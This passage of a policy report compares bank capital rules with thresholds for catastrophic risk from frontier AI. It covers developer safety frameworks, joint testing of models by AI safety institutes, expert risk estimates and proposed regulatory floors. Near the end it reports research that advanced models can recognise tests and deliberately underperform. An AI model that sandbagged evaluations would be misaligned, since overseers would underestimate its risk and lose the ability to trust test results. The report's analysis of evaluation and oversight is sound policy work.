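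Denmark supported the floor's purpose but objected to its effect on the country's specialised mortgage lenders, which it said had "proven low risk exposures". These lenders have no other business to offset the low risk weights from their models.

Loss records can test this claim. If Danish home loans have lost less than the rulebook weight implies, including in bad years, a lower weight for them would make the benchmark more accurate. The evidence would have to come from actual losses, not the banks' own models, and the lower weight should apply to every bank that makes such loans. The EU's relief does not fully meet these conditions. It lowers weights only in the floor calculation, so a small bank without models does not benefit. For loans to companies, it also depends on each bank's own estimate of the probability of default.

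## How far frontier AI risk estimates depend on who makes them

A bank that models its own risk must still meet a minimum capital ratio that regulators set. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, mostly choose both how to measure a risk and how much of it to accept.

California and New York laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). This definition sets no limit on how likely such an event may be.

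### What the EU's code leaves to the developer

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic" risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

Before releasing a model, a developer that follows the chapter estimates each systemic risk and compares the estimate with risk tiers it defined in advance. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, but developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says developers must also allow a safety margin for gaps in their tests and for the chance that someone gets around the safeguards.

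Fixing the tiers in advance makes it harder for a developer to relax its standard once it has a model ready to sell, but two developers can still choose different standards. The code also lets them express an estimate in different forms, from a verbal rating to a probability distribution. If one developer rates a risk "moderate" and another puts it at 1%, nobody can tell which considers its model more dangerous.

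### Three developers, three kinds of threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that describes which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compared the three frameworks' requirements for cyberattacks.

| Framework | Type of cyber threshold | What crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | Capability | The model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit useful vulnerabilities |
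| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harm | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

A model that automates attacks but adds little to the total damage would cross OpenAI's threshold and not Google DeepMind's. The two companies could therefore disagree about whether a model needs stronger safeguards even if they agreed about what it can do.

All three companies have since revised their frameworks or begun to. They still make most of the decisions internally:

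- **OpenAI.** Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A model that reaches "High" may not be released until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", the safeguards must also cover development. In August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing a new version.
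- **Google DeepMind.** The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its assessments as ending in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. A critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the process still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.
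- **Anthropic.** GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recalls that the company's first policy tied each capability level to required safeguards, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time. After a substantial rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for Risk Reports and for outside review of them. Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers.

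State law doesn't impose a common threshold either. Anterola and colleagues point out that the California law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for failing to meet a shared standard. A developer with a lax threshold can therefore comply as fully as one with a strict threshold.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes using independent evaluators and giving the government power to block dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, at companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

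This proposal would make independent testing mandatory, according to Quartz, and would cover four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI to speed up AI development. Outside testers would have less reason than a developer to report a low risk. They might still disagree with one another, and national AI institutes have begun to collect evidence on this.

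### Three institutes test one model

The closest AI equivalent of the banks' hypothetical portfolio exercise took place in October and November 2024, when the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the model's scores from each institute on two benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. One contained school mathematics problems, and the other tested reading comprehension, including some questions that could not be answered from the text.

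| | Singapore | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first results | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Mathematics, after corrections | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

In the first mathematics results, Singapore recorded wrong answers to 10.1% of the problems and the United States to 3.6%, although both gave the model the same eight worked examples. The institutes compared their code and transcripts and traced the difference to their limits on answer length and their methods of extracting the final answer from the text. After they corrected for both, the largest gap shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.6.

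The gap in reading comprehension scores had a different cause. The US institute told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. None of the three made a mistake. A tester who wants to know what a skilled attacker could get out of a model should work hard on the instructions, but the score will then overstate what a casual user gets.

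The pilot used easy, harmless tasks with known answers, so it shows how much testers can disagree even when grading should be simple. It did not measure how much they would disagree about dangerous capabilities.

### Which testing choices change a capability score

A second exercise covered ten languages and included cybersecurity tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes listed the lack of standard grading rules among the exercise's limitations. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested AI agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

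In the cybersecurity part, testers from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two downloadable models, Model E and Model F, on two sets of hacking puzzles, Intercode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 harder tasks). In the standard set-up, each model made ten attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

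| Choice | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Cybench instead of Intercode | Model E's success rate was 10.5% instead of 67.5% |
| Instructions | Two prompts with extra guidance on reasoning | Model E fell from 67.5% to about 62% on Intercode, and Model F from 56.5% to 55.6% or 50.8% |
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | 1.15 instead of 0.55 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%, while Model F was much less sensitive |
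| Tools | One of the main tools removed | Slightly lower success, as the models usually found a way around |
| Token limit | 5 million instead of 2.5 million | Almost no extra successes |

The choice of benchmark mattered most. In a statistical model of all the variations together, instructions and tools had no significant effect, but a higher temperature clearly worsened Model E's results. (The exercise's list of key findings attributes this decline to Model F, but the detailed results show it was Model E.) Testers in South Korea found that temperature had no significant effect on how safely a third model behaved, so a setting may matter for one model and task but not for another.

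A model's score depends on whether testers average its attempts at a task or count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and in the second case it also depends on the number of attempts. On Intercode, Model F solved 57% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others. A model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a task scores 20% on average, but it has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries, which is the figure that matters to an attacker who can keep trying.

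Faults in the tests also lowered the scores. One task named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of technical faults in the records of 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. The models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, so the faults don't explain all of those failures.

The institutes divided the variations among themselves and agreed on a common starting point. Their results therefore show how much each choice affects a score, but not how much the institutes' scores would have differed if each had designed its own test.

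### Disagreement about grading

The other part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. People and two other models graded the results.

One judge's pass-or-fail verdicts differed from the human graders' in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other judge's differed in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question. The human graders counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

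Human graders also disagreed, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. A developer that used a lenient judge could report a safer model without changing the model.

A score can mislead even when evaluators agree on it. One model's pass rate on tests about sensitive information was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute suspected that the model was worse at following harmful instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

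The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), has published shared guidance on how to run evaluations and find faults in them.

### When ten attempts decide

Long tests of dangerous capabilities are expensive, so testers often make only a few attempts. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute first reported three successes in ten and later six in ten.

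With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from 7% to 65% after three successes in ten, and from 26% to 88% after six. Anterola and colleagues list several older models' success rates as below 5%, but ten failures in a row are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. Banks had the same difficulty estimating default risk for borrowers that had never defaulted.

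Anterola and colleagues suggest requiring stronger safeguards once the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's success rate is above zero. They intend this to prevent a single lucky attempt from deciding the outcome, but with the type of interval they use, one success is enough. If a model's true success rate is 10% and two institutes each make ten attempts, each institute has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success, so there is a 45% chance that only one of them reports a crossed threshold.

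The token limit matters here, unlike in the joint exercise, where the models were weaker and wasted their extra tokens. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on the simulated network by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A test can therefore underestimate a new generation of models if it keeps a token limit that made no difference to the previous one.

### From a score to the probability of harm

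Testers can settle many disagreements about scores by sharing their code or making more attempts, but disagreements about what a score means for the world are harder to resolve.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) gave cybersecurity experts a scenario in which a criminal gang attacks a large American company. The researchers told the experts that the gang had a 25% chance of successfully creating and deploying malware without AI, then asked them to estimate how that chance would change if the gang had a model that could solve a particular Cybench task. The fastest human team's times on the five tasks ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

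The experts worked in two separate groups with the same information. They made a first estimate, discussed it within their group and then revised it. These were the ranges for the second task, which took the fastest human team 42 minutes.

| | First estimates | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (four experts) | 35% to 55% | 35% to 45% |
| Group B (three experts) | 25.1% to 30% | 27% to 28% |

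The final averages were 41.5% for Group A and 27.7% for Group B. Relative to the 25% baseline, Group A thought the model added 16.5 percentage points of risk and Group B thought it added 2.7, a sixfold difference.

Both groups knew exactly what the model could do, so running the same benchmark more carefully would not settle their disagreement. Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B replied that developing real malware is messier than solving a puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use such a model well.

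The study was a small pilot with only five complete sets of answers, because two experts left halfway through and the researchers discarded the answers of two others who had misread the question. Participants had only 15 minutes for each task. More time and a more precise scenario might have removed some of the disagreement, since the experts were unsure how good the company's defences were. But the discussions narrowed the range of estimates within each group and left the groups far apart, so agreement among experts who have talked to each other is weak evidence that they are right.

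### A whole attack instead of one step

A later study by the same research organisation, SaferAI, covered complete attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of cyberattack and calculated the expected yearly damage from each. In simplified form:

Expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

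Nine experts estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chances of success and the damage in one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. They disagreed much less about the chances of success, which cannot go above 100%, than about the other factors. They also disagreed more when the hypothetical AI model could solve harder tasks.

Because the formula multiplies the four factors, moderate disagreements about each one can produce a large disagreement about the expected damage. If one expert's estimate is 1.5 times another's for every factor, the first expert's expected damage is about five times as high. If the first expert's estimates are higher for some factors and lower for others, the differences partly cancel out.

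The researchers also asked language models to answer as experts. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were similar to the human experts', but they predicted a lower total risk, and the gap widened as the tasks became harder. They also expressed more certainty in their answers. A developer that replaced human experts with simulated ones might therefore report less risk, though nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

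A single modelling team can also get very different answers by changing one assumption. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their results imply that giving the public access to a model about as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67 billion a year. This figure is proportional to the starting estimate, so it would be about $13 billion at the low end of the interval and about $134 billion at the high end.

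| Yearly cybercrime damage without AI | Damage added by public access | Share of that exposure that would keep added damage at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13 billion | 7.5% |
| $500 billion | $67 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $133 billion | 0.75% |

The added damage exceeds $1 billion in every row, so the case against unrestricted access holds for every starting point in the table. The case for limited access depends on the starting point, because if restricting the model to approved customers cut exposure to 3%, the added damage would be $0.4 billion in the first row and $4 billion in the last. Most of the other inputs are the team's own illustrative assumptions, so the full uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

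### No comparison of catastrophe estimates

None of these figures is a probability of catastrophe. The malware study covers one step of an attack, and the ransomware scenario concerns a small company. The $67 billion is a yearly total, while the California law's $1 billion applies to a single incident. Thousands of small frauds could add $67 billion of damage without any one being catastrophic under the law.

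No published study appears to give estimates from several developers, institutes or modelling teams of the probability that the same AI model would cause a catastrophe. None appears to compare the decisions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make when each applies its own framework to the same model. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence even to propose a threshold based on expected harm.

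The Basel Committee found that when banks used their own models on the same portfolio, the highest capital requirement was 3.1 times the lowest. Nobody has measured how much estimates of catastrophic risk from frontier AI depend on who makes them, so the highest could be three times the lowest or a thousand times.

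## Which bank remedies could support a shared limit on AI risk

Suppose governments agree that no AI model may create more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe in a year. Two assessors examine the same model. Both worry that someone might steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and use them to build a weapon. They split this scenario into four steps and estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened. All the figures in this example are invented.

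| Step | Optimistic assessor | Pessimistic assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights this year | 10% | 30% |
| The weights reach a group that wants to kill many people | 5% | 15% |
| The group builds a working weapon with the model's help | 10% | 30% |
| The weapon causes a catastrophe | 5% | 15% |
| All four steps | 0.0025% (1 in 40,000) | 0.2025% (about 1 in 490) |

The assessors differ by a factor of three at each of four steps, so their overall estimates differ by a factor of 81. The optimistic assessor puts the model at a quarter of the ceiling and the pessimistic one at 20 times the ceiling.

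Bank capital rules reduce the effect of this kind of disagreement. If one bank estimates a probability of default (PD) of 0.05% and another estimates 0.15%, their estimates differ by a factor of 3 but their risk weights by a factor of only 1.9. When probabilities are multiplied in a chain, a threefold disagreement about one of them changes the result threefold. Murray and colleagues used a similar chain in their malware study, with six components, three of which were probabilities that depended on the earlier steps.

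The gap would usually be smaller if neither assessor tended to give lower estimates than the other. If a coin toss decided who gave the higher estimate at each step, their final estimates would differ 81-fold in one case out of eight, differ ninefold in half of all cases, and match in the rest. But a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to choose the lower figure at every step.

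The UK nuclear industry offers a precedent for a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. It considers it unacceptable for a plant to have a higher yearly risk of killing a member of the public, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). But that limit concerns one person's death, and nuclear engineers can test many of the parts that go into their estimates.

### Who has compared Basel with AI

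The most detailed comparison is Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which matches six parts of the Basel rules to AI counterparts for models that developers use inside their own companies. Mehta predicts that developers would game a risk measure as banks have gamed risk-weighted assets (RWA), and proposes a floor, disclosure and outside audits in response.

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) draws on the extra rules for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system. Countries agreed on shared standards for those banks and kept control of the rest of their banking rules. Stauffacher likewise wants a binding AI agreement to cover only extreme risks from the most advanced systems.

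*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares finance with nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity and submarines. All five combine probability estimates with fixed tests that a system must pass. Banks, for example, must show in stress tests that they could survive a severe recession.

These authors don't assess each bank remedy against an agreed ceiling on the probability of catastrophe. The comparisons below are this report's own analysis unless an author is named.

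### A common test case

The Basel Committee found out how much banks' risk models disagreed by having the banks assess identical positions. In an equivalent exercise for AI, every assessor would estimate the probability that the same AI model causes the same catastrophe. National institutes have compared their test scores for the same AI model, but a test score is only one input to such an estimate.

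Besides the model, the organisers would have to specify the catastrophe, the period, the safeguards and who has access. They would also need a common baseline, because developers often estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use different baselines.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2 in 100,000 without AI, 8 in 100,000 with the models already available, and 10 in 100,000 once a new model comes out. The new model's developer would report an added risk of 2 in 100,000 if it used existing models as the baseline, but 8 in 100,000 if it used a world without AI. The choice of baseline changes the reported risk fourfold, even if everyone agrees on the probabilities.

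Governments also have to decide whether the ceiling applies to each model separately or to all models together. If ten models each reach a separate ceiling, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year. A combined ceiling would require governments to divide the allowance among developers. Capital rules avoid this problem because each bank's requirement grows with its own assets.

Two assessors who disagree about the pace of AI progress could also assess the same model very differently. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The median estimate for 2030 was 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly, a 12.5-fold difference.

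Asking many experts the same questions about AI risk is practical. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts to estimate the harm from a common list of AI risks over five years, and 214 completed all three rounds. The questions covered broad categories of risk, but a test case for a shared ceiling would have to describe one particular model in enough detail that the experts were all estimating the same thing.

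### Input floors

A bank may not use a probability of default below 0.05% for a company, however good the company's record. An AI agreement could set similar minimum probabilities for the steps that assessors dispute most, such as the theft of a model's weights.

There is a good case for a floor on the estimated probability of weight theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but it warns that security may be too weak to stop sophisticated attackers. Even if ten developers had suffered no theft in five years, a yearly probability of up to 5.8% for each developer would be consistent with that record, by the same calculation as for the 200 safe companies. Thieves may have succeeded without anyone noticing, and they have more to gain as models improve.

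The table shows what floors would do to the two assessors' results.

| Rule | Optimistic assessor | Pessimistic assessor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floors | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 490 | 81 |
| Theft at least 20% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 490 | 41 |
| Floors of 20%, 10%, 20% and 10% on the four steps | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 490 | 5 |

A floor on the theft step alone halves the disagreement but leaves the optimistic assessor's result below the ceiling. Floors on all four steps reduce the disagreement to a factor of five, but they also make 1 in 2,500 the lowest result anyone can report, so no model could meet the ceiling. A bank subject to an input floor can still make the loan if it holds more capital, while a developer whose result exceeds a fixed ceiling cannot release its model.

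Floors on risk estimates would have to fall when a developer takes steps that an inspector can verify. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes five security levels. A developer at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and one at level 4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state-level attackers. Suppose the minimum theft estimate were 20% at level 3 and 5% at level 4. Moving from level 3 to level 4 could then reduce the lowest risk estimate a developer was allowed to report from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 10,000, which would give it a strong reason to improve its security.

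Someone would still have to justify the 20% and the 5%. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the likelihood of weight theft as an open research question. Inspectors may agree that level 4 is safer than level 3 without knowing by how much. Banks similarly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were.

Mehta also uses an input floor, which sets a small minimum for the reach of any sufficiently capable model. One of the paper's measures multiplies a model's training compute (the number of calculations used to train it) by its autonomy and its reach. Without the floor, a powerful model that is cut off from the outside world would score almost zero, even though its developer could connect it later.

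### Approval of the estimation method

Banks need a supervisor's approval before they use a model to set their capital. Touzet and colleagues describe an AI version in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the work, and a regulator compares the result with a limit set in advance.

A regulator could approve a written procedure for collecting expert estimates, such as the one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). In that procedure, experts discuss their first estimates and then revise them, as in the malware study. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

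The regulator would also have to set a rule for combining the two assessors' results. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 980, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1 in 4,400. Both are above the ceiling, but they differ by a factor of 4.6, so in a closer case the choice of method could easily determine whether the combined result exceeds the ceiling.

Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a risk estimate to a different group of assessors. No single group would then control the final result, and a pessimist's high estimate for one step might offset an optimist's low estimate for another. This makes deliberate underestimation harder, but only if the developer cannot choose all the assessors.

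Approving a method does little good if the regulator cannot tell whether it works. Bank supervisors compare past estimates with actual defaults and trading losses. An AI regulator could make this comparison only for common harms. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 with slow AI progress, or $31 billion with rapid progress. A regulator can check such forecasts within a year or two and drop methods that perform badly. But a method that predicts ordinary fraud well may still be wrong about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

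Neither AI developers nor governments have all the information needed to estimate a model's risk. Koessler and colleagues note that developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about criminals, terrorists and weak points in society. A bank holds most of the data it needs to estimate the risk of its loans, so its supervisor mainly has to inspect that data. An AI regulator would also have to supply some of the data, much of it secret.

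### Why the output floor is hardest to copy

Mehta proposes an output floor for the measure based on compute, autonomy and reach. Any trained evaluator could use a published table to score autonomy and reach, each from 0 to 1. The developer would disclose its own score alongside the standardised score, and auditors could penalise the developer for serious misreporting.

Suppose a developer rates its model at 0.3 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach, which multiply to 0.06. The table gives 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.30. If the floor were 72.5% of the table's result, as in the Basel rules, the developer would have to use 0.2175, about 3.6 times its own figure. Compute is the same in both calculations, so it doesn't affect this ratio.

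This could work for Mehta's measure, which indicates how much damage a model might do if it went wrong, but it would not produce a probability to compare with 1 in 10,000. A fixed ceiling would also need a fixed scale, and Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the most advanced or most widely used system. If the most widely used system doubled its reach, every other model's reach score would halve even though those models had become no safer.

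An output floor for the probability of catastrophe would need a standardised estimate that does not rely on the developer's own inputs. The Basel rulebook can assign a 100% risk weight to loans to unrated companies because banks have made millions of such loans and recorded the losses. There is no comparable record of how often a given type of AI model causes a catastrophe. If the standardised estimate used the developer's own figures for theft or misuse, it could fail like the floor for correlation portfolios, which varied more than the results of the models it was meant to limit.

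The floor's percentage is also a problem. A 72.5% floor leaves some room for a bank's model because the model and the rulebook usually give results of similar size. For example, Bank C's models gave 54% of the standardised total. The table shows how the same percentage would affect the optimistic assessor's estimate of 1 in 40,000.

| Standardised estimate | Floor (72.5%) | Final result | Within the ceiling? |
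|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40,000 (optimistic) | 1 in 55,200 | 1 in 40,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 4,400 (geometric mean) | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 6,100 | No |
| 1 in 490 (pessimistic) | 1 in 680 | 1 in 680 | No |

In the last row, the optimistic assessor could raise the estimate 58-fold without changing the final result. The outcome depends almost entirely on the choice of standardised estimate. In that case, governments would do better to drop the developer's estimate and argue directly about the standardised one.

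A much lower percentage would leave more room for honest disagreement, but a floor at a tenth of the geometric mean would be about 1 in 44,000, too low to raise the estimate of 1 in 40,000. When reasonable estimates differ 81-fold, a floor low enough to allow for that disagreement will also allow most deliberate underestimates.

### A cruder limit that ignores estimates

Regulators added the leverage ratio after the financial crisis because banks had used models to shrink their reported risk, according to GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*. The nearest counterpart for AI is a limit based on training compute, which outsiders can measure much more easily than the chance of a catastrophe.

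Stauffacher proposes that the binding rules apply to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations and have shown capabilities well beyond earlier systems. The compute threshold is 10 to 100 times the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. It is objective, but the capability condition brings back some of the disagreement about how to test models.

Compute is also a poor measure of danger. A model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a larger one that writes advertisements. A limit on compute encourages developers to get more capability out of each calculation, just as the leverage ratio encourages banks to make riskier loans. If training became twice as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take an eighth as many in three years and fall below the threshold. Stauffacher accepts that the threshold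 would need regular review.

Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models need closer examination. Such a filter is weaker than the leverage ratio, which a bank must meet whatever else its supervisor finds. A compute limit that worked like the leverage ratio would forbid all training above a certain size, even when the resulting model would be safe.

Other crude limits could specify the precautions a developer must take. A rule might require security level 4 for every model above a certain size, or forbid developers from publishing the weights of such models. The US Navy takes a similar approach to submarines. According to Touzet and colleagues, it requires engineers to provide measurements and test results before it certifies that a hull is watertight, and does not accept probability estimates because nobody can verify them.

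Touzet and colleagues doubt that developers can yet give such firm evidence about AI models themselves. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, and a model may circumvent a rule that seemed clear. But an inspector can verify who has access to the weights and how well the developer protects them. In the example, these checks would address the theft but would not establish how much the model would help to build a weapon.

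Koessler and colleagues also suggest a compromise between risk estimates and crude limits. A company or regulator would use a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, such as 1 in 10,000, to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous without stronger safeguards. Developers would then test their models for those capabilities. If a regulator set the capability limits for everyone, experts would debate that probability once rather than for every model. Each developer would have less room to choose convenient assumptions, but an error in the common limit would affect them all.

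### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A large bank has thousands of loans, so its supervisor can soon see when its estimates are badly wrong. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are harder to check, because a catastrophe may happen only once. Suppose ten developers each run a model like the one in the example for ten years. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.25% if the optimistic assessor is right and 18% if the pessimistic one is. Either way, there would most likely be no catastrophe, so a decade without one would do little to show who was right. The ten developers would have to go almost 150 years without a catastrophe to rule out the pessimistic estimate with 95% confidence.

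This calculation assumes the ten models fail independently. Mehta points out that a way around one developer's safeguards may also work on other developers' similar models. One event could then affect several developers at once, as a recession affects many borrowers.

Capital also absorbs losses when a bank's own estimates are wrong, which a ceiling on the probability of an AI catastrophe cannot do. If an AI model causes a catastrophe, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in its release, and no developer could hold enough money to compensate them. Mehta adds that a central bank can lend to the financial system in a crisis, but nobody has an equivalent tool for stopping a dangerous AI system that has spread.

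AI models may also behave differently when tested. Mehta cites research showing that advanced models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Assessors who relied on such a test would all underestimate the risk, and their agreement would make the result look reliable. AI also changes within months, whereas the Basel Committee took almost two years to turn its 2016 proposal into final rules.

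Bank supervisors can restrict a model or demand more capital under published rules. Government powers over AI are less settled. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the US government regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models that were already public. The government can evidently act against a model, but a shared limit would require it to justify its decisions under a standard that other countries also accept.

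An international supervisor is even further away. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports a US-led body with China as a member. Such a body could set standards without legal authority of its own, as the Basel Committee does. But the Committee's members already had national supervisors who could inspect banks and enforce the rules. Mehta notes that neither of the two US agencies proposed for a similar role in AI can require developers to report incidents.

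Mehta considers the objection that Basel-style ratios would make AI regulation look more precise than it is. In response, Mehta proposes treating the measures as trial instruments and testing them in exercises before anyone relies on them. This is reasonable for a pilot, but a legal ceiling would need more than that, because a developer could lose billions of dollars over an estimate that nobody can check.

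### What is easier with AI

The European Central Bank had to choose which loan models to inspect. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, so a regulator with enough skilled staff could examine every one in depth.

Assessors can also examine the same real AI model, whereas bank supervisors had to use hypothetical portfolios. A copy of an AI model is identical to the original, so several teams could test the system that the developer plans to release and repeat the tests when methods improve.

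This advantage depends on outside testers having the same access as the developer's own staff. If they see less, the two groups may disagree because they saw different evidence rather than because they judged it differently. Mehta proposes counting an hour of testing in full if the tester can examine the model's internals, but at 20% if the tester can only send it questions. On that scale, 1,000 hours by an outside team with basic access would count the same as 200 hours by a team with full access. Mehta calls these weights placeholders.

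Giving copies of the model to several institutes would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from, so assessors should work on the developer's secure computers where possible. The regulator would then have to make sure the developer could not watch the tests or change the model between visits.

### Using a flawed measure to find outliers

A common estimate could be useful even if nobody trusts its absolute value. Murray and colleagues, who modelled complete cyberattacks, argue that publishing detailed numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. The two assessors would have little to discuss if they published only "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Publishing their estimates for all four steps would let a security expert examine the theft estimates and a biologist examine the chance of building a weapon.

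Published estimates would also show when one developer's figures were far below everyone else's. Regulators could then ask that developer for evidence without first deciding which figure was right. European banks' estimates of companies' default probabilities converged mainly because the outliers moved closer to the rest, so questioning outliers can have an effect.

As with banks, the developer whose estimate differs from the rest may be the one that is right. Having few developers helps inspectors but makes comparison less reliable. The Basel Committee could compare each bank with 31 others. With only three or four developers, a change in one developer's method can move the median a long way, so a regulator would also need estimates from independent teams.

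A consistent measure could also support a limit on increases in risk. Suppose two assessors both think that a new model is twice as dangerous as the developer's last one. The optimistic assessor's estimate rises from 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 40,000, and the pessimistic assessor's rises from about 1 in 980 to 1 in 490. Their estimates still differ 81-fold, but both assessors would find that the new model breaks a rule against exceeding the old model's risk.

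This rule works only if each assessor's bias stays the same from one model to the next. It would also allow whatever level of risk the old model posed, which the optimistic assessor would put at an eighth of the agreed ceiling and the pessimistic assessor at ten times the ceiling.
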